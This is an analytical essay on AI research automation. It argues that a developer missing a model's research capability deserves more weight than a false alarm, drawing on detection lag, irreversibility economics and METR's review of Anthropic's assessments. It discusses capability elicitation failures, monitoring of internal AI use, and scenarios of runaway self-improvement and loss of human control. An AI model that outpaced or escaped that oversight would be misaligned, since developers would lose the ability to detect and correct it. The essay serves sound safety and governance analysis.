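# Irreversibility and detection lag as reasons to weight a missed automated AI research capability heavily

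## What is a missed AI research capability?

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to develop AI, from writing code to choosing experiments. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to 1964, when the early computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion". Companies now openly pursue this automation. OpenAI has announced that it wants a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and building one is part of the first goal listed in its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026).

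A developer must test a new model to find out how close it is to automating AI research, and the result can be wrong in two ways. A miss is a judgement that a model lacks a capability, or falls below some threshold, when it actually has the capability or exceeds the threshold. A false alarm is the reverse. Some argue that a miss is much worse because the company immediately uses the model for research, the gains may compound, and the time left to correct the mistake shrinks while nobody is aware of it.

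### What there is to automate

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides AI research into four stages. Researchers come up with ideas and decide which to pursue. They design experiments, which in practice involves a lot of coding, debugging and data collection. They run the experiments, sometimes across many machines at once, and watch for failures. Then they analyse the results, which inform the next round of ideas.

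In their report on a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Toner and her co-authors instead divide the work by job. Research scientists form hypotheses, try to explain unexpected results and decide which projects get compute, the computing power a company uses to train and run models and carry out experiments. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs and look for efficiency gains.

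At the time of the workshop, AI was helping most with engineering. One participant from a leading company described using internal tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built alone. There is less evidence about the scientific side. Chan and colleagues point to an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, and in some cases beat human experts. They also observe that existing benchmarks concentrate on software engineering and mostly leave out generating and ranking ideas. So the benchmarks mainly test an ability that is already evident, and they would probably give little sign that a model had become good at picking research directions.

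Research can be automated to different degrees. A researcher who asks a model for hypotheses has automated a small part of the first stage. With more automation, people spend less time doing experiments and more time checking that a model has designed and run them properly. At the far end, teams of AI systems carry out all four stages. This range has no obvious dividing line, so a developer that wants to act at some point along it has to choose that point itself.

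### Where the developers draw the line

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or restrict a model. Several companies, including Google DeepMind, publish safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI have approached the research threshold quite differently.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities overall improve. The new rate must be double both the rate the company would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it has actually seen without them over at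 least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or compute, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making as much progress in one year as previously took two. In Anthropic's example, a baseline year triples the compute behind a model and triples the efficiency of the algorithms, so effective scale grows ninefold. Because these gains multiply, a year at double the rate increases effective scale by a factor of 81 (nine times nine). If compute still only triples, algorithmic efficiency has to grow by a factor of 27, which is three triplings in a year instead of one. Algorithmic progress must therefore go three times as fast for overall progress to go twice as fast.

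In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of the nonprofit evaluator METR calculates how much more labour it would take to find better algorithms faster. Finding them takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, so that output grows with the square root of each, then tripling the speed of discovery with the same experiment compute requires nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up, Cotra puts the requirement at roughly four to nine times.

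Uplift is how much more a researcher produces with AI help than without it. The acceleration factor is how many times faster overall AI progress is than it would be without AI help, and it is usually much smaller than uplift. In its published policy history, Anthropic (2026) explains that readers of its February wording could confuse a doubling of researchers' productivity with a doubling of progress. In April it specified a doubling of progress.

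The words "or expect" have already mattered in practice. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares this filing with the system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier. In the system card, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the filing concerns a trajectory and the system card concerns a single model.

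What does crossing the line set in motion? At Anthropic, mostly a programme of work:

- ambitious research projects on security;
- complete logs of critical AI development activity, which AI systems search for threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, human or otherwise;
- systematic checks on whether its models behave as intended;
- internal attacks on its own safeguards that find more holes than its established bug bounty programs do;
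- risk reports on all of this, with at least one outside reviewer.

Under Anthropic's current policy, a model crossing the AI research threshold does not trigger an automatic pause. The original policy came closer to requiring one. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company had committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The current version still commits Anthropic to delay as needed if it has, or will imminently have, a model over the threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. Its more demanding safety recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic declines to promise to follow them alone.

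OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for several categories of risk, including AI self-improvement. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The requirement for safeguards during development matters more for research automation, because a model can speed up research inside the company without being released.

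The framework dates from April 2025 and is still in force. OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach in May, and in September used it to designate its first Critical model. That designation was for cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. The self-improvement evaluations listed in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) test for the High level.

OpenAI's Critical test for self-improvement depends at least partly on ability, namely that of a "superhuman research-scientist". The critique *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that models already outperform people at some narrow tasks, and that OpenAI should give the public a criterion if it means more than that. It also objects that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card without an outside evaluator.

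Whether a threshold is defined by a model's ability or by the pace of research affects how soon anyone can learn that a model has crossed it. A developer can in principle test an ability before it gives the model to its researchers. It can observe a change of pace only after the research has happened, because, as Zinner points out, the work behind a faster benchmark trend is over by the time the trend is visible. Forecasting the pace avoids this delay, but the verdict then depends on the accuracy of the forecast.

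### Getting the verdict wrong

For a threshold defined by ability, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Verdict: over the threshold | Verdict: below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **The model has the ability** | Correct alarm: the safeguards start when they should | Miss: research use continues without the safeguards |
| **The model lacks the ability** | False alarm: the company pays for safeguards it does not yet need | Correct clearance: work continues as before |

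For a threshold defined by pace, the rows describe the company's rate of progress instead of a model. A developer can therefore judge every individual model correctly and still miss that the threshold has been crossed, if heavy use of a series of modest models has doubled the company's overall rate of progress.

A miss can happen in several ways. Testers may fail to draw out an ability the model has. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. Testers may also see the model pass a test and misread the result, for example by wrongly concluding that the test was easy. Or they may see the ability clearly but wrongly judge it to be below the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section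 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers this a plausible account of Anthropic's models of 15 July, though most of the researchers closest to the question lean against this view.

METR calls the threshold in that case an early warning threshold because it is set below the dangerous level, so that crossing it leaves time to prepare. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. Missing an early warning leaves less time to prepare, and how much that matters depends on how far the threshold is below the dangerous level.

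Better testing would help with the first two of these errors, but testing has been getting harder. A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them, and evaluators then have to rely on other evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic said that ruling out the then-current version of its research threshold was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had included both the pace of improvement and the difficulty of measurement in the full title of their paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

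### The argument for weighting a miss more heavily

The case has five premises.

1. Recognition comes late. There is a detection lag, a stretch of time between a capability coming into existence and someone who is able to act recognising it.
2. The company uses the model for research in the meantime. This is internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release.
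3. That use speeds up further progress.
4. Some of the results cannot be undone in the time left. The decision window, which runs from recognition to the point after which a response no longer prevents the harm, may be too short or may already have closed.
5. A false alarm costs less, and the company can correct it.

Therefore a miss deserves more weight than a false alarm when a developer decides how much evidence it needs before it raises the alarm.

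The premises make a stronger case together than separately. In a made-up example, some dangerous level of capability is 24 months away at the old pace and recognition takes six months, which leaves a decision window of 18 months. If the unrecognised model doubles the pace from the start, the dangerous level is 12 months away and the window is only six months. Doubling the pace cuts the window by two thirds because the time to the dangerous level halves but recognition still takes six months.

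Premise 2 is the least contested. Toner and colleagues found that researchers at the leading companies often begin using new models before the public gets them. For premise 3, Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems improve software, the improvements yield more capable AI systems, and those systems make further improvements, with as many copies running in parallel as the compute allows. They also provide part of the case for premise 4, which is that institutions already take years to understand and respond to a new technology, with no guarantee that they will speed up when AI does. The most serious version of premise 4 is what some leaders in the field have called an "irreversible loss of human control". Participants in the Georgetown workshop disagreed widely about how likely such an outcome was, but broadly agreed that runaway scenarios were possible and that preparation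 for them should begin now.

Premise 5 is weaker than it looks. Its intuitive appeal comes from option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. A company that holds a model back can release it next month, but a company that has let the model reshape its research cannot easily undo that. However, the harm from a false alarm depends on how the company responds. Extra logging and an outside review take money and staff time. A unilateral pause may do considerably more harm, and Anthropic gave this as a reason for rewriting its policy, arguing that if one developer stops while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace. The harm from a miss also depends on the response, since recognising a capability helps only if the company then acts differently. A lighter response reduces both the harm from a false alarm and the benefit of catching the capability.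 It can therefore raise or lower the cost ratio on which the argument depends, which is the harm from a miss divided by the harm from a false alarm.

Sceptics have three replies, aimed at different premises.

Some object that research progress is gradual. Some participants in the Georgetown workshop saw AI in research as an ordinary extension of earlier tools, comparable to the move from machine code to modern programming languages. If each model adds only a little, only a little can accumulate before someone finds the error, which leaves time to correct it. This objection is mainly to premise 4. It holds only if the detection lag is also short, since small steps add up over a long lag.

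An objection to premise 1 is that acceleration is observable. Researchers who work with a model every day should notice when it starts doing their jobs, whatever the formal tests show. AI agents also leave logs and intermediate outputs, which Chan and colleagues think make their work easier to audit than a person's. This objection is more persuasive about people inside a company than about anyone outside it. Although METR had unusually wide access to Anthropic's data in the autumn of 2026, Anthropic redacted from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative.

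The remaining objection, to premise 3, is that compute limits the whole process. Experiments need chips as well as ideas, so if a company had many more artificial researchers but the same number of chips, most of the researchers would have to wait to run experiments. Cotra's arithmetic already includes a mild version of this limit, since up to nine times the labour only doubles progress. In a stronger version, the gains would stop altogether. Chan and colleagues accept that compute shortages and the difficulty of fitting AI into real work could dampen the acceleration, but they still find at least some speed-up plausible. METR's assessment counts more strongly against the objection. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR as finding that capabilities at Anthropic have been advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times,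 and observing no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the individual bottlenecks, among other material.

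## Why should an irreversible error count for more?

After testing a model, a developer is left with a probability that the capability is present, and it has to act on one verdict or the other. Call the probability p, the cost of a false alarm F and the cost of a miss M, and let a correct verdict cost nothing. Acting as if the capability is present goes wrong only when it is absent, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. Acting as if it is absent has an expected cost of pM. The developer does better to act as if the capability is present when

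pM > (1 − p)F, or equivalently p > F / (F + M).

This applies the principle in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) that an automatic classifier should choose the verdict with the lowest expected cost, even when another verdict is more likely to be correct.

The line depends only on the ratio M/F, because dividing through by F turns it into 1/(1 + M/F). It is at 50% if the two errors are equally bad, and at 1/21, or about 4.8%, if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. A developer that acted every time the probability was exactly 1/21 would, on average, raise 20 false alarms for each real capability it caught. Those 20 false alarms would together be as bad as the one miss it avoided, so the developer would be no worse off than if it had not acted.

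M is the hard part to estimate. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) points out that analysts have not even thought of many of the catastrophic harms advanced AI might cause, let alone observed them. Expected cost depends on the average of M, so a small chance of an enormous M can determine where the line falls. Suppose a miss has a 90% chance of being twice as bad as a false alarm and a 10% chance of being 200 times as bad. The average ratio is then about 22, and the line falls at 4.4%. If the 10% chance is instead 1%, the line rises to 20%. It is hard to see how anyone could tell these two cases apart at present, so the formula is more useful for showing what a developer must believe to justify its choice than for producing a number.

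One option is to ignore the probabilities and avoid the worst outcome. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (the term refers to hazards that nobody can assign a probability) identifies serious problems with this approach when it would impose high costs, create new risks or give up very large benefits. All three could plausibly apply to AI research automation.

### Keeping the choice open

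The formula has no term for irreversibility. A permanent harm is usually larger, so it raises M, and adding a further weight for permanence may count it twice. But in two 1974 papers, economists found a separate reason to treat irreversible acts differently.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to clear-cut logging. In a made-up example of their argument, logging is worth 60, and the standing forest will turn out to be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal chances, so 50 on average. An owner who had to decide now should log. But if a year's wait would reveal the forest's value, the owner could keep it if it is worth 100 and log it for 60 if it is worth nothing, which gives 80 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 20 more than logging now, minus any loss from the delay.

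That 20 is the option value, which exists because the owner can log a standing forest next year but cannot restore a logged one. Henry reached a similar result in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) while studying a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible choices too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

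The option value depends on the owner learning something during the year's wait. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) quotes Fisher's later list of the conditions: uncertainty about future costs and benefits, a prospect of reducing that uncertainty over time, and at least one irreversible alternative. If the owner would know no more next year than today, logging is the better choice, 60 to 50, and the option value is zero.

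### When the news comes too late

Irreversibility makes it worth waiting for information before committing. Detection lag is a separate problem for a company that has already gone ahead and is counting on finding out afterwards whether that was a mistake, because the information may come too late to use.

Take a model that has the capability with probability 0.1. Restricting it costs 4 either way. Proceeding costs nothing if the capability is absent. If the capability is present, proceeding costs 10 if the company catches the error in time and 100 if it does not. Let q be the chance of catching it in time. The expected cost of proceeding is

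0.1 × [10q + 100(1 − q)] = 0.1 × (100 − 90q) = 10 − 9q.

Proceeding is better only if 10 − 9q < 4, which means 9q > 6, or q > 2/3. Even if the odds are nine to one that the model is harmless, the company should restrict it unless the chance of catching the error in time is greater than two-thirds.

The same costs also give the break-even probability for any q. Restricting is better once the probability of the capability exceeds 4/(100 − 90q).

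| Chance of catching the error in time | Expected cost of proceeding when the capability has probability 0.1 | Probability of the capability above which restricting is better |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 40% |
| 90% | 1.9 | 21% |
| 67% | 4 | 10% |
| 50% | 5.5 | 7% |
| 0% | 10 | 4% |

The F/(F + M) rule applies here too, with F equal to 4. M is now the loss from proceeding with a capable model, minus the loss of 4 that restricting it would have caused anyway. The ratio M/F rises from 1.5 in the top row to 24 in the bottom row, so the probability needed for an alarm falls tenfold. This change comes from detection alone, since the two possible harms are the same in every row.

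In this example, irreversibility is the extra harm of 90 from late rather than early discovery, and lag is the chance, 1 − q, that discovery is late. The expected extra harm is their product, 90(1 − q). It is zero if late discovery does no more harm than early discovery, or if the company always finds out in time.

Lag also justifies spending on faster detection, whereas irreversibility justifies spending on information before going ahead. Suppose a short hold for testing costs 1 and shows for certain whether the capability is present. Nine times out of ten it is absent, and the company proceeds at no further cost. Otherwise, the company restricts the model and pays 4. This plan costs 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.4 on average, compared with 4 for restricting the model immediately. Proceeding without the hold is then the best choice only if its expected cost is below 1.4, which requires q to exceed about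 96%. If the company had to decide before the test finished, the hold would be useless and the threshold for q would fall back to two thirds.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

That test applies to a model that nobody is using yet, but some facts may emerge only through use. Economists who study AI adoption disagree about whether to expect learning over time or only through use. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about risks over time and conclude that adoption should be gradual. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that if harms show up only through use, learning generally favours faster adoption.

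Gans's model has two periods. The more widely society adopts AI in the first, the more likely it is to see any harm before choosing again. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if it is harmful, does damage of 4 per period, and the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. If society cannot learn whether AI is harmful, full adoption in the first period is best as long as the probability of harm is below 25%. If society can learn and can reverse the adoption, the limit rises to 39%, because adoption helps reveal whether the technology is harmful. If society can learn but cannot reverse the adoption, the limit falls to 15%. Above that, society does better to hold back some adoption in the first period, so that it can still avoid further adoption if it discovers harm.

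AI developers learn both by testing a model's abilities before use and by observing the pace of research afterwards. Gans's argument therefore counts more against caution when a threshold is defined by pace than when it is defined by abilities, because a company that holds a model back learns little about the pace it would have produced. But his case for acceleration also requires the harm to become visible before the next decision, which a company with a long detection lag cannot count on.

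A developer has options between holding back and going ahead. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) compares full deployment with waiting and with a limited pilot, which costs something but leaves the larger decision open. A developer could do the equivalent by giving a new model to one research team. The pilot is worth its cost only if it puts the developer in a better position to make the later decision and the developer can withdraw the model afterwards.

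Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning and study a technology that nobody can scale back. They prove that a cap on how much the technology can grow in each period, adjusted as information arrives, gives a regulator the best worst-case guarantee. The worst case covers whatever the firm might privately learn and a range of ways in which its interests might differ from society's. Going slower than the cap also has option value, since the firm can still stop at a low level if bad news comes. A cap is practical when the worry is a missed capability, because a company can measure how much of its research it has handed to a model and limit the rate of increase without first judging the model's capabilities correctly. Setting the limit still takes some judgement of the risk.

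### Does the prospect of learning always favour caution?

*Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) compares people who face the same uncertainty today but expect different amounts of information before their next decision. It shows that if today's choice is all or nothing and one option is irreversible, expecting more information never makes anyone switch to the irreversible option, because information is useful only to someone who can still act on it. Similarly, a planner deciding how much farmland to pave over for highways should pave less now the more they expect to learn. Information matters only if it could change the next decision, so being able to distinguish two findings that would lead to the same decision has no value.

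The result does not hold in a simple problem about saving. Consumption is irreversible, since nobody can save money already spent. A saver who expects to know more next year about investment returns has a reason to save more now, to have money to invest when the information comes. But better information also improves the saver's prospects, which is a reason to worry less about the future and spend more today. Which effect is larger depends on relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value to the saver. The prospect of more information raises saving if relative risk aversion is below 1, lowers saving if it is above 1, and makes no difference if it is exactly 1. Epstein found a similar ambiguity for a firm that must order machinery before it knows what price its product will sell for.

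*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* later suggested that the preference for flexibility holds more widely than most economists had recognised, and that it holds whenever information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases. It still fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods.

A developer deciding whether to release a model to its researchers at all is in Epstein's all-or-nothing case if the release is irreversible. More often, the developer decides how much work to hand over and with what safeguards, and then the saver's second motive plausibly has a counterpart. A company that expects excellent monitoring next year might hand over more work now or use weaker safeguards. That would be reasonable only if next year's monitoring could still limit the effects of this year's use, since otherwise the information would arrive too late.

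### Precaution has sunk costs as well

Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, raises a more troublesome objection, that irreversibility can favour waiting as well as acting early. Environmental damage can be permanent, so acting early has an option value. But a power company cannot recover what it spends on pollution-control equipment, so waiting until the need is clearer also has an option value.

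In his basic model, the harm done by each unit of pollution changes unpredictably over time, and a planner can at any time pay a sunk cost to end emissions. With no uncertainty, the planner acts when the present value of the harm from one more unit of emissions equals the cost of preventing it. With uncertainty, the planner waits until the harm is larger by a factor of γ/(γ − 1), where γ is a number above 1 that falls as the harm becomes more volatile. With a discount rate of 4%, no upward trend in the harm and annual volatility of 20%, γ is 2, so the planner should wait until pollution is twice as harmful as an ordinary cost-benefit calculation would require.

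Pindyck gets the same result when the amount of pollution fluctuates instead, even if the pollutant never decays. In one of his numerical examples, the planner should act immediately if there are no fluctuations, wait until 6.74 million tons have built up if fluctuations are moderate, and wait until 16.21 million if they are large. This is because adopting the policy permanently commits society to its cost, while a short delay adds only the emissions from that period.

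So in these models more uncertainty means more delay, while the argument about misses requires the opposite. Pindyck assumes that the whole cost of the policy is sunk, and accepts that this may be extreme. But he also reports a result by the economist Charles Kolstad that if the policy has no sunk cost, faster learning means society should pollute less at the start. If the cost is partly sunk, the effect could go either way.

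Pindyck's model has no detection lag, which is an important difference from AI research automation. Its planner always knows how much harm pollution is currently doing and is uncertain only about the future. Waiting for a higher threshold is sensible for a planner who will notice on the day the harm crosses it, but a developer that notices six months later has to act at a lower level to get the same result. Delay also does little harm in the model because emissions continue at a constant rate. If AI progress compounds, each month of delay may do more harm than the one before, though whether it compounds is disputed.

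His point about sunk costs still holds, and it bears on the choice of precaution. A company can cancel extra logging next quarter, but it cannot recover six months of paused research. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) offers a partial answer, which is that the costs of early intervention, such as extra guardrails after worrying test results, often grow in proportion to the measures taken. This seems right for guardrails, but much less so for a pause that makes a company lose its lead.

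### What has to hold here

Sunstein thinks irreversibility is too common for a developer to avoid all this by adopting a simple rule against irreversible harm. Time runs in one direction, so in a sense every loss is permanent, including an afternoon spent playing tennis instead of working. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible in a stronger sense, but it is too minor to need a special principle. Irreversibility makes serious harms worse, but a harm can be permanent and still be small. Both sides of a choice also often carry irreversible risks. Cutting fossil fuel use, for instance, may increase reliance on nuclear power, which has permanent risks of its own.

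Sunstein does not reject the option argument. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he had recommended that regulators buy an "option" to prevent an irreversible harm later if they do not know how large or likely the harm is. He also thinks the permanent losses from climate change justify the permanent costs of cutting emissions. He reaches that view by comparing the losses on each side, and a developer has to do the same. Holding back a model that could have helped with research also causes a permanent loss, because people never get back the time during which they would have had the results.

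Developers would still have to decide how much research to give up for a small reduction in the risk of losing human control over AI, even if, as some would say, that harm does not belong in such a comparison. Sunstein discusses a similar thought about the extinction of species, which many people regard as different in kind from any loss of money. He takes this as a reason to think about the loss in a certain way, but it does not by itself determine which precautions to take.

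The argument for giving a miss extra weight therefore holds only if the harm from a miss would be large, permanent, and worse than any permanent losses the precaution causes. There must also be a substantial chance that the company would discover its error too late, and the precaution must either have only minor downsides or be mostly reversible.

Restriction must also prevent the harm. The worked example assumed that restricting the model removes the danger, but a rival with a similar model might carry on. If restricting a capable model still leaves an expected harm of 30, the expected loss from restriction is 4 + 0.1 × 30 = 7. Proceeding is then better when 10 − 9q < 7, so q, the chance of catching the error in time, must exceed one third rather than two thirds.

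Option value adds to the case only if the company learns something during the delay that could change what it does next. A company that restricts a model and runs no further tests gets no option value. Detection lag may still justify the restriction, but that justification depends entirely on how likely the company is to recognise the capability in time.

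## How long can a capability go unrecognised by its developer?

The examples so far treated detection lag as a single number, but inside a company it is made up of several delays with different causes. A usable model has to exist, someone has to test it, someone has to interpret the results, and the people with the power to act have to accept the verdict. Strictly, the lag ends there, and the time then spent building safeguards uses up part of the decision window. In practice, though, a month spent arguing over test results leaves a company just as exposed as a month spent installing a logging system.

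The fullest public record of such a chain covers Anthropic's models between February and November 2026. Anthropic assessed the risk from automated research twice in that period, and METR reviewed both assessments.

### Where the time goes

It is hard to say when a model starts to exist, because training produces a series of saved versions, or checkpoints, and staff may already be using an early one while training continues. Anthropic gave its own staff Claude Opus 4.6, the main subject of its February *Risk Report* (2026), before releasing it to the public, as it had done with its other leading models. A developer that times its tests to the public release can therefore finish them after its researchers have begun using the model.

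Anthropic now reviews models before internal use as well. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes this early review as much shorter and consisting mostly of discussions among key people. The review relies mostly or entirely on evidence from older checkpoints, so it can miss an ability that appears late in training. For an unreleased model it calls Model 2, Anthropic partly compensated for this by at first letting staff use the model only where controls were better.

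Testing probably takes longest for the abilities that matter most. In February, Anthropic's staff said Opus 4.6 could not manage ambiguous week-long tasks by itself. A model working at a human pace needs a week for each attempt, and then someone has to judge the result. The ability to choose research directions takes even longer to test, because it may take months to learn whether a direction was any good.

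People take longer to interpret a result that contradicts what they expect. Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Someone who expects that will reasonably want a lot of evidence before believing in a twofold speed-up.

The company then has to accept the finding that its model has crossed the threshold, which may be expensive. Mowshowitz expects that if a leading developer's model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find some other way to ignore the crossing. Mowshowitz also expects that the developer would act on an obviously risky model even if it were technically below the threshold. If that is right, acceptance depends mainly on how worried the leadership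 already is, and having a threshold would make little difference to how quickly the company acts.

Anthropic plans to complete its list of safeguards by the time its models reach the threshold, but in Mowshowitz's view it was not close to completing all of them in August. If the remaining work takes six months, detecting the capability on the day a model reaches the threshold would be six months too late to finish on time.

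### How a fixed test wears out

Saturation affects both testing and interpretation, and some arithmetic helps to explain why. A standard formula from educational testing gives the chance p that a test-taker of ability a solves a task of difficulty d:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a)).

A test score responds most to a small gain in ability when the model solves about half the tasks. If p is the share of tasks it solves, the score rises at a rate of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50%, 0.09 at 90%, and about 0.02 at 98%. Random variation in the score also shrinks near the top, which partly makes up for the lower sensitivity. With both effects included, the number of tasks a tester needs to detect a given small gain is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), so a tester needs almost 13 times as many at 98% as at 50%.

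Real tests can stop measuring improvement sooner than this, because some tasks contain mistakes that would make even a perfect model fail them. When a model scores 95%, faulty tasks may account for all of the remaining 5%.

A fixed test has an evaluation window, the period in which models can solve some of its tasks but not yet nearly all of them. METR measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. A test whose tasks take a person between 1 and 16 hours covers four doublings in length. METR used to estimate one doubling every 7 months, which would make the window 28 months long. *METR Time Horizons* instead puts growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months, which would shorten the window to about 14 months.

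Evaluators can extend the window by adding harder tasks, as METR did in the update that *METR Time Horizons* describes. But new tasks take time to build. If they take six months, that is about a fifth of a 28-month window and over two fifths of a 14-month one. Models can help write the tasks, as they already do for training. They are less help in establishing that a task takes a person 16 hours, because a person has to do it.

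If testers have properly drawn out a model's abilities, a low score on a research test is good evidence that the model cannot do research, but a high score is weaker evidence that it can, because the test covers only a small, well-defined part of the job. So when models begin to pass a test meant to rule the capability out, the developer loses its evidence that the capability is absent and gains little evidence that it is present. Whether the developer then risks a miss or a false alarm depends on what it assumes when it does not know.

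### February: sixteen people and a score of 0.613

In February 2026, Anthropic judged the risk of a catastrophe from automated research to be very low, on the grounds that Opus 4.6 was not at, or very close to, the point of fully automating research in important fields. It used AI research as an early proxy for the other fields.

The formal tests gave this conclusion limited support. Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24 of 45 hard software problems, so that test could still measure improvement. But it had saturated, or nearly saturated, most tasks in an internal suite on improving machine-learning code and training small models. On another suite, which included scaled-down versions of projects that Anthropic's researchers had worked on, it scored 0.613. This was too high to rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher, which required a score below 0.6.

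The score passed the threshold by only 0.013. If the suite consisted of independent pass-or-fail tasks, it would need about 5,700 of them for a gap that small to exceed two standard errors, the usual rough test for ruling out chance. The suite's designer also set the threshold by judgement. Crossing it is therefore weak evidence of danger, but a score of 0.59 would have been equally weak evidence of safety.

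Anthropic also asked 16 of its technical staff whether, with better tools and supporting software, Opus 4.6 had more than a 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of them thought so. Besides its trouble with week-long tasks, they said the model lacked taste, revised its plans poorly when it learned something new, and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities. The same people estimated that the model had increased their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%.

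Anthropic also measured the pace of progress by how much extra compute an older model would need to match a newer one. Its best estimate was that progress had been fairly steady for about a year, but it had low confidence in this.

### METR's objections in May

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic's determination but rejected the argument for it. Most of the objections concerned the survey, because Anthropic was relying mainly on it now that most of the autonomy tests had saturated.

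METR's most serious complaint about the survey's design was that the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answers as sixteen who put it at 1%. By the rule in the previous section, a developer that considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm should act on any probability above 4.8%, but it could not tell from these answers whether its staff put the chance above or below that. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

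Five of the 16 had at first chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to believe that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. Following up only the alarming answers could only lower the total, because Anthropic would not have contacted anyone who had mistakenly answered too low.

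One of the five never directly answered the question. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this as a no. The correct tally was 15 people below 50% and one who had not directly answered. METR dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

The wording may have influenced people too. Staff could see from the survey's title and opening line that it would help decide whether the model had reached Anthropic's next safety level, and the crucial question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR treated the wording and the small sample as minor issues and was more worried about calibration. Its own randomised trials of AI and programmers' productivity had given it reason to doubt that people accurately judge how AI affects their work. It was especially doubtful about people who had spent little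 time with a model and had to guess what it could do with better tools.

Even a perfect survey would have left another objection, that AI can speed up research enormously without automating all of it. Anthropic had ruled out full automation and concluded that the risk was low. METR gave the example of a company whose models do all the engineering, run all the experiments and analyse the results, while people still choose the direction. Nobody there would call the model a replacement for the researchers, but progress could still be several times faster. The survey results contained a hint of this, because the typical respondent reported doubled output with the model, but by Anthropic's count none of them considered it a likely replacement for a junior colleague. Anthropic's present threshold includes a test for a doubling of progress, which answers at least part of this objection.

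METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's report alone. Private correspondence with the company, including examples of the model's mistakes, helped persuade METR. The decisive evidence came later, from METR's own evaluations and from months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of science.

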